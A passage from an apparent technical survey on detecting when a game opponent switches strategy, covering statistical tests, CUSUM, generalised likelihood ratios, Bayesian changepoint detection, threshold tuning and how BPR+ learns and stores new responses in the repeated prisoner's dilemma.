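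1. The agent chooses one or more scores for how well a sequence of actions fits the model. One score averages the probability of each observed action divided by the probability of the model's most likely action. Another measures the overlap between the observed and predicted frequencies of the actions.
2. It draws a sequence of actions from the model for the situations that actually occurred, and subtracts that sequence's score from the opponent's. The running average of this difference is the test statistic $q$.
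3. It draws $N$ more sequences and calculates the same statistic for each. These show what to expect if the model is right.
4. It fits a curve $f$ to the simulated values and rejects the model if $f(q)/f(\mu)$ is below 0.01, where $\mu$ is the curve's highest point. The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, because the values are often lopsided early in play.

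Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call this ratio an approximate p-value, but it differs from the usual p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. On a symmetric bell curve, a result with a ratio of 0.01 lies about 3 standard deviations from the centre, where the usual p-value is 0.24%. The test therefore requires stronger evidence to reject a model than its 1% level suggests.

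Using several scores helps because each can miss some changes in strategy. If the model predicts two actions with equal probability, the ratio score is always 1, even if the opponent plays the same action every time. In that case, the overlap score would fall from 1 to 0.5.

The test doesn't require the opponent's actions to be independent or to follow the same distribution in every round, so the model can be any rule based on the history of play. But the agent must observe the opponent's actions, know which actions are possible, and be able to deduce from its own observations anything else the opponent sees. Because the statistic averages over the whole interaction, a late switch would affect it only slowly. Against an opponent that switches strategies, the agent would have to restart the test regularly or limit it to recent rounds.

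Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 rounds each, half with a correct model of the opponent and half with a wrong one. The opponents chose at random among up to 20 actions, with new probabilities each round. With most combinations of scores, the test was correct in nearly all rounds. The overlap score failed when used alone because all these opponents had about the same long-run action frequencies.

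The test was less reliable against opponents that reacted to the agent. Across 78 games with two actions per player, it usually accepted correct models but often failed to reject wrong ones. The agent's own play had never led to the situations in which the model and the opponent differed, so even a well-calibrated test needs drift exploration. When the agent moved at random instead, accuracy improved considerably, although it stayed fairly low for opponents controlled by neural networks.

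Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, makes much stronger assumptions about the opponent. The model is a fixed set of action probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$, and the opponent must choose independently in each round. A chi-squared test checks the frequencies. If action $j$ occurred $n_j$ times in $n$ rounds, the statistic is

$$X = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{(n_j - np_j)^2}{np_j}.$$

A second test checks independence by counting runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same action. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, Ganzfried rejects the model if either test is significant at 2.5%.

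The second test detects patterns that don't show up in action frequencies. An agent could win every round against an opponent that repeats rock, paper, scissors by predicting the cycle. Over 51 rounds, this opponent plays each action 17 times, the same number expected from a uniformly random player. But it produces 51 runs, compared with an expected 35, a difference of almost five standard deviations.

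Ganzfried applied the tests to 500 people who each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The tests rejected uniformly random play for 195 of them, including 168 for whom only the runs test was significant. Fifty rounds each are too few to support Ganzfried's conclusion that the other 305 were following the random strategy. For a player who chose rock 45% of the time and divided the rest equally, $X$ would average about 5, below the roughly 7.4 needed to reject random play. Failing to reject a stored model is therefore weak evidence that it is right, particularly soon after a switch.

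Tit-for-Tat breaks the independence assumption because its moves copy the agent's. An agent could still use Ganzfried's chi-squared test separately for each state, since a stationary strategy has fixed action probabilities within a state. Each test would have less data.

### Reserving probability for "none of these"

The agent can also keep its belief and add a hypothesis that covers every strategy outside the library. This hypothesis needs its own likelihood. In a game with four possible rewards, the simplest choice is to give each reward a probability of 0.25.

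In the example with strategies A and B, suppose the agent initially assigns 1% of its belief to "none of these" and splits the rest equally between A and B. If every reward has likelihood 0.02 under A, 0.001 under B and 0.25 under "none of these", the agent's belief that the strategy is new rises to 19% after one round, 76% after two and 98% after three. As with its other beliefs, the agent must keep this one above a minimum value.

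This approach works better than BPR+'s threshold for a strategy whose rewards are unpredictable. If two rewards are equally frequent and the strategy's model gives each a likelihood of 0.48, that still exceeds the uniform hypothesis's 0.25. But the approach can miss a new strategy that resembles an old one. Suppose a known strategy always gives 3 points, and its model assigns that reward a likelihood of 0.94 and the other three 0.02 each. If a new strategy gives 3 points in 70% of rounds, the old model still fits the rewards better on average than the uniform hypothesis does, so the agent will settle on the old strategy. Under BPR+, the average likelihood would be about 0.66, and the agent would declare a new strategy. The uniform hypothesis fits better only if the share of 3s falls below about 66%.

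Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version for continuous environments, called MBCD. For each alternative model $k$, it keeps a CUSUM statistic that compares the alternative with the current model:

$$W_k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; W_k + \log\frac{p_k}{p_{\text{current}}}\right).$$

One extra statistic stands for an unseen environment. This environment is assumed to give every observation the likelihood that the current model would give one $d$ standard deviations from its prediction. When the model predicts a single number and misses by $x$ standard deviations, the statistic changes by $(x^2 - d^2)/2$, but it can't go below 0. With $d = 2$, a miss of 3 adds 2.5 and a miss of 1 subtracts 1.5. The agent keeps its current model until a statistic passes a threshold. It then switches to the model with the highest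 statistic, or creates a new model if the extra statistic is highest.

In tests on a simulated running robot, MBCD detected a faulty joint or a changed target speed within a few steps, and reused its old models when earlier conditions returned. Alegre and colleagues derive its false alarm rate from theory that assumes two known distributions. That theory doesn't fully apply to the extra hypothesis, which assigns every possible observation the same likelihood and so isn't a true probability distribution.

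### What can mislead the tests

Bad luck can make a known strategy look new. Suppose a version of Tit-for-Tat mistakenly defects in 10% of rounds and the agent's model of it is correct. While the agent cooperates, the usual reward has likelihood 0.9 and the reward after a mistake has likelihood 0.1. With $n = 7$, one mistake lowers BPR+'s average to 0.79 and stays in the average for seven rounds. This is below $\rho = 0.8$, so BPR+ raises a false alarm if the other stored models fit no better.

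Win rates are also noisy. An agent that wins 80% of its games will have a win rate below 70% in about 9% of 20-game windows, but in fewer than 1% of 100-game windows. Longer windows therefore reduce false alarms but delay detection.

Known strategies can also look new in unfamiliar states. After a stray defection, for example, always cooperating with Pavlov earns 0 points a round instead of the usual 3. If the performance model covers only the usual case, the zeros look like a new strategy, or like Bully if the library contains it. An agent can avoid this mistake by modelling the opponent's action in each state and giving little weight to states in which it has few observations. MBCD similarly predicts with several neural networks and widens its predicted range of outcomes where they disagree. But the wider range makes it harder to notice a new strategy that differs only in those states.

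Mixtures of known strategies cause a different problem. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives the example of an opponent that chooses at random in each round between "always A" and "always B". Once both actions have appeared, each strategy has likelihood zero and Bayes' rule fails. Adding the likelihoods from different rounds instead of multiplying them gives the correct answer of one half each. But if the library contains "always A" and "A or B with equal probability", and the opponent always plays A, adding makes the belief in "always A" settle at two thirds instead of 1.

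*Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* models the opponent as a mixture of stored strategies and estimates how often it uses each one. The method, SLME, calculates the probability that each strategy produced each past play, sets each strategy's weight to the average of its probabilities, and repeats. Experiments in a small poker game and a bargaining game measured regret as a fraction of the regret of an agent that assumes uniformly random play. Against mixtures, an ordinary belief method had a regret between 0.07 and 0.15. SLME's regret fell below 0.01 once it had observed as many plays as the opponent had distinct decision situations.

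Against opponents that no mixture could reproduce, both methods did no better than assuming random play. So mixtures let a library cover more strategies, but the agent still needs a test for strategies that no mixture can reproduce. SLME also assumes that the weights stay fixed, so an opponent that switched strategies halfway through could look like an equal mixture of the two.

### When a missed strategy matters

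Against some new strategies, the agent earns exactly what it earns against a known one, so it may miss the switch. As with switches between known strategies, the loss from missing it varies. The agent loses nothing if an unseen Pavlov replaces Tit-for-Tat during mutual cooperation, but it loses 2 points a round if an unseen Tit-for-Tat replaces Bully while the agent is defecting.

*Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation* defines two opponent strategies as observationally equivalent if they produce the same distribution of observations whatever policy the agent uses. As long as the agent observes its own payoffs, equivalent strategies have the same best responses, so it never needs to tell them apart. Failing to detect a switch does harm only when the two strategies look the same under the agent's current policy but would look different under another.

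A detectable difference can be harmless too. In the robot experiment, MBCD treated a headwind as normal conditions and lost little reward, because the wind barely changed how the robot moved. Treating every difference as a new strategy can lower the agent's score. Suppose an opponent chooses between Tit-for-Tat and Bully with equal probability in each round. Neither stored model fits, but always cooperating is still the best response and earns 1.5 points a round. An agent that moved at random for 50 rounds to learn the strategy would earn 1.25 points a round. It would lose about 12 points in total and learn a policy it already had.

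Albrecht and colleagues show that accurate predictions are not an agent's only aim and that it can sometimes succeed without them. In one example, the opponent alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent has to match its move once. The agent has two models, "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated", and each is wrong about half the time. Both correctly predict the second move, so the agent succeeds by then at the latest. If its only model is "right, left, repeated", it chooses the wrong side every time. They also prove that, in general, wrong models do no harm if the game moves between states with the same probabilities as it would if the agent knew the true strategies.

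An agent can't check that condition against a strategy it has never seen. As a practical safeguard, Albrecht and colleagues suggest including a model that keeps learning from the opponent's moves. As the model's predictions improve, the agent's belief gradually shifts towards it. In the matching game, any standard learning method would eventually learn that the opponent alternates.

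## Setting thresholds and window lengths

Two averages describe the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. The mean time between false alarms is the average number of rounds until an alarm when the opponent never switches. The expected delay is the average number of rounds between a switch and its detection. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, notes that no detector with a given mean time between false alarms has the shortest delay for every possible switching time. Lorden therefore compared detectors by their worst-case delay.

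### Counting wrong predictions

Both averages are easy to work out for DriftER's rule, which restarts learning after $n$ wrong predictions in a row. Suppose each prediction is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, and let $E_n$ be the average number of rounds until $n$ errors in a row. The agent first waits $E_{n-1}$ rounds for $n-1$ errors in a row and then plays one more round. With probability $p$ that round completes the run, and otherwise the count starts again from zero:

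$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + (1-p)E_n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E_n = \frac{E_{n-1}+1}{p} = \frac{p^{-n}-1}{1-p}.$$

$E_n$ is the mean time between false alarms when calculated with the error rate before the switch, and the expected delay when calculated with the error rate after it.

For example, suppose the agent cooperates with a version of Tit-for-Tat that mistakenly defects in 10% of rounds, and the opponent then switches to cooperating at random half the time. The agent always predicts cooperation, so its error rate rises from 10% to 50%:

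| Errors needed for an alarm | Rounds between false alarms | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in a row | 110 | 6 |
| 3 in a row | 1,110 | 14 |
| 4 of the last 5 | 3,170 | 15.5 |
| 4 in a row | 11,110 | 30 |
| 5 in a row | 111,110 | 62 |

Requiring one more consecutive error before signalling a switch makes false alarms ten times rarer but roughly doubles the detection delay. The "4 of the last 5" rule, an example of DriftER's 2015 version, raises fewer false alarms than requiring three errors in a row and is only 1.5 rounds slower.

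Detecting a smaller change in the error rate requires a longer window. If the error rate is $p$, the share of errors in a window of $w$ rounds has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/w}$. As a rough guide, the alarm level should be at least three standard deviations above the old error rate and at least one standard deviation below the new rate. If the old rate is 10%, this takes about 12 rounds for a new rate of 50%, 46 rounds for 30% and 169 rounds for 20%. The window also has to be much shorter than the time the opponent keeps a strategy, or it will usually contain data from two strategies. Against an opponent that switches every 100 rounds, no window can reliably detect a rise from 10% to 20%.

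MDP-CL's window is harder still to set, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues wrote that its best value can be known only after the game.

### What DriftER's theorem guarantees

DriftER's theorem assumes that the opponent makes a mistake or explores with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per round and doesn't switch during the learning phase. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues state that if

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{\log\delta}{\log\varepsilon}\right),$$

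DriftER detects the switch with probability $1-\delta$. Noise alone produces $n$ errors in a row with probability at most $\varepsilon^n$, which is at most $\delta$ if $n \ge \log\delta/\log\varepsilon$. (The formula uses $O$ notation, which normally gives an upper limit, but this argument needs a minimum.) For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, $n$ must be at least 3.

This limits the chance that a particular run of $n$ errors is noise, but it doesn't limit the delay in detecting a switch. If the new strategy makes only 20% of predictions wrong, three errors in a row take 155 rounds on average to occur, and under shadowing they may never occur.

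The limit also applies to one stretch of $n$ rounds, and a long game contains many such stretches. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 rounds without a switch is about 59% for $n = 3$, 9% for $n = 4$ and 1% for $n = 5$. To keep it below $\delta$ over $T$ rounds, the agent needs roughly

$$n \ge \frac{\log\bigl(T(1-\varepsilon)/\delta\bigr)}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

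In practice $\varepsilon$ must also allow for the errors of an imperfect model. In the Power TAC market, for example, a model is wrong a third of the time even without a switch. At that rate, an agent that makes one prediction per round gets three errors in a row every 39 rounds on average.

### CUSUM

Counting rules treat every error alike and ignore most correct predictions. CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 and MBCD adapts, weighs each observation by how much more likely it is after the switch than before. Each round, the agent adds $\ln(f_1(x)/f_0(x))$ to a running total, where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the probabilities of an observation $x$ before and after the switch. If the total becomes negative, the agent resets it to zero. The agent declares a switch when the total reaches a threshold $h$.

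If the error rate is 10% before the switch and 50% after it, a wrong prediction adds $\ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61$ to the running total and a correct one subtracts 0.59. The average change per round is $-0.37$ before the switch and $+0.51$ after it. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long run of correct predictions can't build up a deficit that later errors would have to overcome.

*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) cites Lorden's proof that the mean time between false alarms is at least $e^h$. The "four in a row" rule has a mean of 11,110 rounds between false alarms, so a threshold of $h = \ln(11{,}110)$, about 9.3, is enough to match it. After the switch the statistic rises by 0.51 a round, so the delay is about $9.3/0.51 \approx 18$ rounds, compared with 30 for four errors in a row.

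The actual advantage is larger because $e^h$ is a conservative lower bound on the mean time between false alarms. The statistic usually overshoots the threshold, and allowing for this gives a mean of about $6.6\,e^h$ for these error rates. A threshold of 7.4 is then enough for a mean of 11,000 rounds, and the delay falls to about 15 rounds.

The 0.51 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(f_1\|f_0)$, the average evidence for the switch that each observation provides once it has happened. Lorden showed that when false alarms must be very rare, the shortest possible worst-case delay is about

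$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D(f_1\|f_0)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the required mean time between false alarms, as *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) recounts. CUSUM achieves this. In the example, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 4.5 rounds to its delay, whereas a fourth error in a row adds 16.

A fixed threshold still leads to a false alarm eventually. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, keep the chance of any false alarm below $\delta$, however long the game, by raising the threshold over time:

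$$h_t = \ln\frac{\zeta(r)\,t^r}{\delta}, \qquad r > 1, \qquad \zeta(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} i^{-r}.$$

With $r = 1.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the threshold is about 12.8 at round 125, which means a delay of 25 rounds. They also prove that the delay of any detector with this kind of guarantee must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the game's length.

### When the new strategy is unknown

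CUSUM needs $f_1$, the probabilities after the switch. For a switch to a stored strategy, the agent can take them from its library and run one statistic per strategy. For an unseen strategy it has to guess, and a poor guess can delay detection. A CUSUM designed for a 50% error rate rises on average only if the actual rate is above about 27%. If the new strategy makes 20% of predictions wrong, the statistic tends to fall and may take a very long time to reach the threshold. If every prediction is wrong, CUSUM with $h = 9.3$ needs six errors to detect the switch, so the simpler rule of four errors in a row is faster.

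The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) replaces both unknown distributions with the ones that best fit the data. For every possible switching time $k$, it measures how much better two separate averages explain the $n$ observations than a single one does:

$$G_n = \max_{1\le k<n}\bigl[k\,D(a_k,m_n) + (n-k)\,D(b_k,m_n)\bigr].$$

Here $a_k$ is the average of the first $k$ observations, $b_k$ the average of the rest and $m_n$ the average of all $n$. For predictions that are right or wrong, these averages are error rates, and

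$$D(x,y) = x\ln\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) uses this version in experiments on reinforcement learning, with the threshold $\ln(n^{3/2}/\delta)$. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 100 rounds and 50% from then on, and $\delta = 0.01$. If the errors arrive at exactly these rates, $G_n$ passes the threshold about 38 rounds after the switch, when the threshold is about 12. CUSUM with a rising threshold takes about 25 rounds, so not knowing the two error rates adds about 13.

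The GLR estimates the old error rate from the same data, so it also needs enough rounds before the switch. Huang and Veeravalli prove their guarantee for a much higher threshold, about 55 at this point in the game. Their statistic uses a different distance, which is $D(x,y) = 2(x-y)^2$ for right-or-wrong predictions. If the error rate rises from 10% to 50% after only 100 rounds, and errors arrive at their average rates, the statistic can reach at most 32, however long the opponent keeps the new strategy. The proven threshold is therefore of little use in games of a few hundred rounds, and an agent would have to find a lower one by simulation.

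Bayesian change-point detection also works without a known alternative. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track a probability distribution over the run length $r_t$, the number of rounds since the last change. The user supplies a hazard $H$, the chance of a change in each round. If changes come every $\lambda$ rounds on average, $H = 1/\lambda$. In each round the algorithm does the following:

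1. For each possible run length, it predicts the new observation from the data in that run alone.
2. It multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability that this prediction gave to what actually happened.
3. It moves a share $1-H$ of each result to a run length one round longer, and the remaining share $H$ to a run length of zero.
4. It rescales the results to add up to 1.

A new run starts with a broad prior instead of a particular alternative, and the algorithm learns the new error rate as data arrive. For example, suppose 10 of the first 100 predictions were wrong and the next few are all wrong. With a uniform prior on the error rate, and leaving out the possibility of a change earlier than these errors, the probability of a change is:

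| Successive errors | Expected change every 100 rounds | Expected change every 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 16% |
| 4 | 92% | 53% |

So $\lambda$ acts like a threshold, but its effect is small. Making it ten times larger delays the alarm by only about one error here. With a constant hazard, the probability that the run length is exactly zero equals $H$ whatever the data, so an alarm has to use the total probability of all short run lengths.

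*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* mentions R-BOCPD-UCRL2, a 2023 algorithm that combines a restarting version of Bayesian online changepoint detection with optimistic exploration. Bayesian detection and the GLR both need more computation than CUSUM, which stores only one number. Bayesian detection stores one probability per possible run length, and the GLR compares every possible switching time. To reduce the computation, Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths whose combined probability is below about $10^{-4}$, and Huang and Veeravalli limited the GLR to the last 700 switching times in their simulations.

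### Detectors that hardly ever fire

A detector with a cautious threshold can look correct and still be useless. MASTER, a well-known algorithm for changing environments, restarts when its rewards fall below the level its theory guarantees in an unchanging environment. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that in problems with few states and actions, this test cannot raise an alarm before about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ episodes. They also found an error in the proof of MASTER's performance guarantee that they believe cannot be repaired.

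Their own method, DARLING, applies the GLR directly to rewards and transitions. It sets aside some episodes for probing, in which the agent acts at random, and uses only these for detection. Each combination of state, action and step has one test for rewards and one for each possible next state. Running more tests requires higher thresholds to keep the overall chance of a false alarm the same. The prisoner's dilemma with four states and two actions would require 8 reward tests and 32 transition tests. Dividing a 1% overall chance of a false alarm equally among these 40 tests adds $\ln 40$, or 3.7, to each threshold.

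DARLING earned the highest total reward in all the experiments with abrupt changes, which lasted 50,000 episodes and had up to 659 changes on average. How much of this came from detection is less clear. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ episodes, the share of probing episodes before the first restart is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{\sqrt{SAH}}{2\sqrt{T}\,\log^2 T}.$$

If $SAH = 1{,}000$, this gives about 30 probing episodes out of 50,000. At the threshold used in the experiments, a test needs at least 14 observations to raise an alarm, even if every observation changes from 0 to 1. Most combinations would have had fewer. Taken literally, the formula therefore implies that alarms were rare in problems of this size, and the underlying learning algorithm may account for some of the performance.

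In its proof, *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) distinguishes late detection caused by too few observations from late detection caused by a detector that fails despite having enough. Lowering the threshold mainly helps when the detector has enough observations. When it has too few, the agent has to probe more often, so it should choose its probe rate and threshold together.

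### Putting a price on each mistake

The best threshold depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let $C$ be the points lost in an unneeded learning phase, $d$ the points lost per round of delay and $N$ the number of rounds the opponent keeps a strategy. If false alarms come every $A$ rounds on average and the expected delay is $D$, the expected loss per strategy is about

$$L = \frac{N}{A}\,C + D\,d.$$

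The learning phase after a real switch doesn't appear because the agent needs it whatever the threshold.

In the example, cooperating with the error-prone Tit-for-Tat earns 2.7 points a round, and moving at random earns 1.85. An unneeded learning phase of 60 rounds, about as long as BPR+ took to detect and learn Bully, therefore costs about 50 points. Once the opponent cooperates at random half the time, cooperating earns 1.5 points a round and defecting 2.5, so each round of delay costs 1 point. The expected losses are:

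| Errors needed for an alarm | Opponent switches after 200 rounds | Opponent switches after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in a row | 97 | 461 |
| 3 in a row | 23 | 59 |
| 4 of the last 5 | 19 | 31 |
| 4 in a row | 31 | 35 |
| 5 in a row | 62 | 62 |

Among the "in a row" rules, requiring three errors is best if the opponent keeps a strategy for between about 20 and 395 rounds, and requiring four is best from there up to about 7,900. The agent therefore needs only a rough idea of how often the opponent switches. A threshold that is too low can do much more harm than one that is slightly too high.

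For CUSUM, $A$ is about $6.6\,e^h$ and $D$ about $h/0.51$. Setting the derivative of $L$ to zero gives

$$h = \ln\frac{0.51\,C\,N}{6.6\,d}.$$

The best threshold is 8.3 for $N = 1{,}000$, with a total loss of about 18 points, and 6.7 for $N = 200$, with a loss of 15. Doubling $C$ or $N$ raises the best threshold by only 0.7 and the delay by 1.4 rounds. This calculation also suggests that a constant threshold is reasonable when a false alarm causes a moderate, fixed loss. Huang and Veeravalli's rising threshold is better suited to an agent that must avoid even one false alarm.

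These losses can differ a lot between games. If the old response is still the best one after the switch, $d$ is zero and an alarm has no benefit. If the agent tries its stored responses before it starts learning, it may lose only a few points to a false alarm.

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs* (2025) argues that an alarm shortly before a change does little harm, and it penalises early alarms more the earlier they are. That makes sense for a warning about an intruder or a heart attack, but not for a learning agent, which would then fit one model to data from both the old and new strategies.

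### Calibrating by simulation

The formulas assume independent errors and known error rates, so an agent's designer should check the settings in simulated games. Published scores are often a poor guide to how well a detector works without such tuning. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues chose BPR+'s likelihood threshold and window by experiment, then tested them with a library that lacked only the Bully strategy, and in longer games that began with an empty library. Both tests used the same three strategies.

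Hernandez-Leal and colleagues ran the main R-max# comparisons with each algorithm at its best settings, so the scores show what each can achieve after tuning to these opponents. In the bargaining game with random switches, R-max# CL's average score ranged from 1.70 to 2.11 points across seven reset times, with a mean of 1.92. The longest reset time tested gave the best score, so a longer one might have done better. Picking the highest of several noisy averages also exaggerates performance. If seven settings were equally good, the best of the seven would score about 1.35 standard errors above their true average.

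A fairer procedure keeps tuning and testing apart:

1. Collect as many different opponent strategies as possible, including ones that make mistakes, and set some aside for the final test.
2. Put some of the remaining strategies in the library and treat the others as new. Rotate them so that each strategy is sometimes known and sometimes new.
3. Simulate games with switches at random times, as well as games without any. Include switches back to earlier strategies and switches that shadowing hides.
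4. For each setting, count how often the agent reaches each verdict, record the delays and add up the points lost.
5. Choose the setting with the lowest average loss. If several are about equally good, choose one whose neighbours also do well, since it is less likely to have won by luck.
6. Fix the settings, then run the final test with the strategies set aside in step 1, again using some as known and some as new.

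The counts in step 4 form a table with three possible situations and three verdicts:

| What happened | Verdict: unchanged | Verdict: known strategy | Verdict: new strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | Correct | Drops a good response | Unneeded learning phase |
| Switch to a known strategy | Late detection | Correct if it names the right one | Relearns a stored response |
| Switch to a new strategy | Late detection | Plays a response meant for another opponent | Correct |

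A single accuracy figure would hide the differences between these mistakes. If 95% of the simulated rounds contain no switch, an agent that always answers "unchanged" is right 95% of the time and never adapts.

Rare false alarms take many rounds to measure. At one per 11,110 rounds, an estimate accurate to about 10% needs roughly 100 false alarms, or 1.1 million rounds, which are easy to simulate in a game as small as the prisoner's dilemma. The simulations also need a variety of new strategies. A million games in which Bully is the only new strategy would show precisely how well the agent recognises Bully, but would give little idea of how it would handle an opponent that differs from its stored models in only one state.

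## Learning and storing a response during play

When the agent declares a strategy new, it has to learn how the opponent now behaves, compute a response and store both in its library. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues designed BPR+ to do this while the game continues. Its learning phase is tabular, meaning the agent keeps separate counts for each combination of state and action, so it is practical only in games with few such combinations.

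### From counts to a policy

The learning phase works as follows:

1. The agent explores for a number of rounds, for example with random moves, and records each state, action, reward and next state.
2. It estimates the induced MDP's transition probabilities $\hat T(s,a,s')$ and average rewards $\hat R(s,a)$ by counting, as MDP-CL does.
3. It solves this MDP by value iteration. Starting from zero, it repeatedly updates the value of every state until the values stop changing:

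$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\Bigl[\hat R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Bigr].$$

4. From then on, it plays the action that gives the maximum in each state.

Suppose Bully is missing from the library and the agent makes 20 random moves against it, starting from mutual cooperation. The counts might look like this:

| Last round (opponent, agent) | Agent's move | Times tried | Next state | Average reward |
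|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | cooperate | 1 | Defect, cooperate | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | cooperate | 5 | Defect, cooperate | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | defect | 5 | Defect, defect | 1 |
| Defect, defect | cooperate | 4 | Defect, cooperate | 0 |
| Defect, defect | defect | 5 | Defect, defect | 1 |

Bully defected every time, so each estimated transition has probability 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two states in which the opponent last defected each have a value of 1 after the first sweep of value iteration, 1.9 after the second and 2.71 after the third, approaching $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Because the two states have equal values, defecting beats cooperating by 1 point in every sweep, and the agent learns to defect.

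The agent has no data on the other three state-action pairs. This doesn't affect its response, because Bully's play never leads back to them, but simulations on the learned model have to start from a state with data.

A few visits per pair are enough here because Bully never varies its move. If an opponent cooperated half the time in some state, ten visits would give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of 0.16. The agent also has more to learn against Tit-for-Tat, where it can reach all eight pairs. After 20 random moves, it has still not tried about 0.6 of the eight on average, and after 50 moves, about 0.03.

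### Adding the strategy to the library

BPR+ identifies opponents by comparing rewards with its performance models, so it needs one for every combination of policy and strategy. It produces the missing ones by simulating policies on the stored MDPs. If the library already holds Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov, adding Bully requires these simulations:

| Simulation | Rewards | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
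| Old policies against Bully | 0 for cooperating, 0 or 1 for playing Pavlov | When Bully returns, the agent is playing an old policy and can't link its low rewards to Bully |
| Defecting against Bully | 1 | The agent may recognise Bully but doesn't know what its new response would earn |
| Defecting against Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov | 1 against Tit-for-Tat, 1 or 4 against Pavlov | If Bully gives way to Pavlov, the agent can't interpret the 4 points it earns by defecting |

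Without the old policies' results against Bully, the agent would probably declare Bully new each time it returned and learn a response to it again, which would defeat the purpose of the library.

Adding an entry to a library of $k$ strategies and $k$ policies requires $2k+1$ simulations, which take computing time but no rounds of the real game. Their accuracy depends on the stored MDPs, so an error made in the learning phase carries over into the performance models.

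Hernandez-Leal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each list of simulated rewards, which suits this game poorly. Defecting against Bully always earns 1, so the fitted standard deviation is zero and the agent has to set a minimum. Defecting against Pavlov earns 1 and 4 alternately, so the fitted curve peaks at 2.5, a reward that never occurs. Its density there is 65% higher than at 1 or 4. With only four possible rewards, a table of their frequencies would avoid both problems.

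### The two online-learning experiments

In the first experiment, BPR+ started with models of Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov. The opponent played Tit-for-Tat, Bully, Pavlov and Bully again, for 100 rounds each. When Bully first appeared, the agent's beliefs and rewards began to oscillate. The agent took about 60 rounds to detect and learn Bully, but only about 3 to recognise it when it returned at round 300.

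Random moves lose half a point a round against Bully, so saving 57 rounds gains about 28 points. The experiment shows that the whole procedure can work, but it tested only one sequence of strategies, and Bully is about the easiest strategy to learn.

The second experiment was harder. BPR+ started with an empty library and played 2,000 rounds against an opponent that chose one of the three strategies at random every 200 rounds. These are the averages over 100 games:

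| Agent | Average reward | Standard deviation | Points below the omniscient player per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient player | 2.32 | | |
| BPR+ | 2.17 | 0.27 | 300 |
| A priori MDP-CL | 2.11 | 0.24 | 420 |
| WoLF-PHC | 1.77 | 0.19 | 1,100 |

BPR+'s lead of 0.40 over WoLF-PHC is about 12 standard errors. Its lead of 0.06 over a priori MDP-CL is about 3% of the reward, or 1.7 standard errors if the two played independent games. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues report this smaller lead as statistically significant, which is plausible if both agents faced the same sequences of strategies, because much of the variation between games probably came from how often the opponent drew Bully. Each phase of Bully lowers the highest possible average by 0.2. If the opponent draws ten phases independently, this alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.3.

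Learning explains perhaps half of BPR+'s shortfall. If BPR+ took 60 rounds to detect and learn each strategy, and earned about what random moves earn during that time, it would lose 60 points each against Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov and 30 against Bully. It presumably lost the remaining 150 points to drift exploration and to switches that it detected late or misread.

BPR+ averaged 2.24 in Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' test with a full library, but the difference between that and this 2.17 is a poor measure of how much reward BPR+ loses by having to learn. The omniscient player averaged 2.53 in the full-library test, so the opponents there must have played Bully less often, and BPR+ was further below the maximum than it was with an empty library.

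### When learning pays

A new response is worth learning only if enough rounds remain to use it. Let $N$ be the number of rounds for which the opponent will keep the new strategy and $L$ the length of the learning phase. Compared with the best stored response, the agent loses $c$ points a round while learning and gains $g$ points a round afterwards. Learning pays if

$$(N-L)\,g > L\,c.$$

Suppose the agent is cooperating with Tit-for-Tat and earning 3 points a round when the opponent changes to Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Cooperating still earns 3, but alternating between defection and cooperation would earn 3.5. If the agent learns by playing random moves for 60 rounds, it averages 2.75 points a round and loses $60 \times 0.25 = 15$ points compared with cooperating. It then needs another 30 rounds at 0.5 extra points to recover them. Learning raises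 the agent's total score if the opponent keeps the strategy for more than 90 rounds.

The agent doesn't know $g$ before it has learned the response, but it can calculate an upper limit. No reward in this game exceeds 4, so an agent earning 3 can't gain more than 1 point a round. If learning loses the same number of points as before, the agent shouldn't start with fewer than 75 rounds left, whatever the new strategy is. In other cases, the agent may lose nothing by learning. For example, an agent that is defecting against an unseen Tit-for-Tat earns 1 point a round, and would average 2 by moving randomly.

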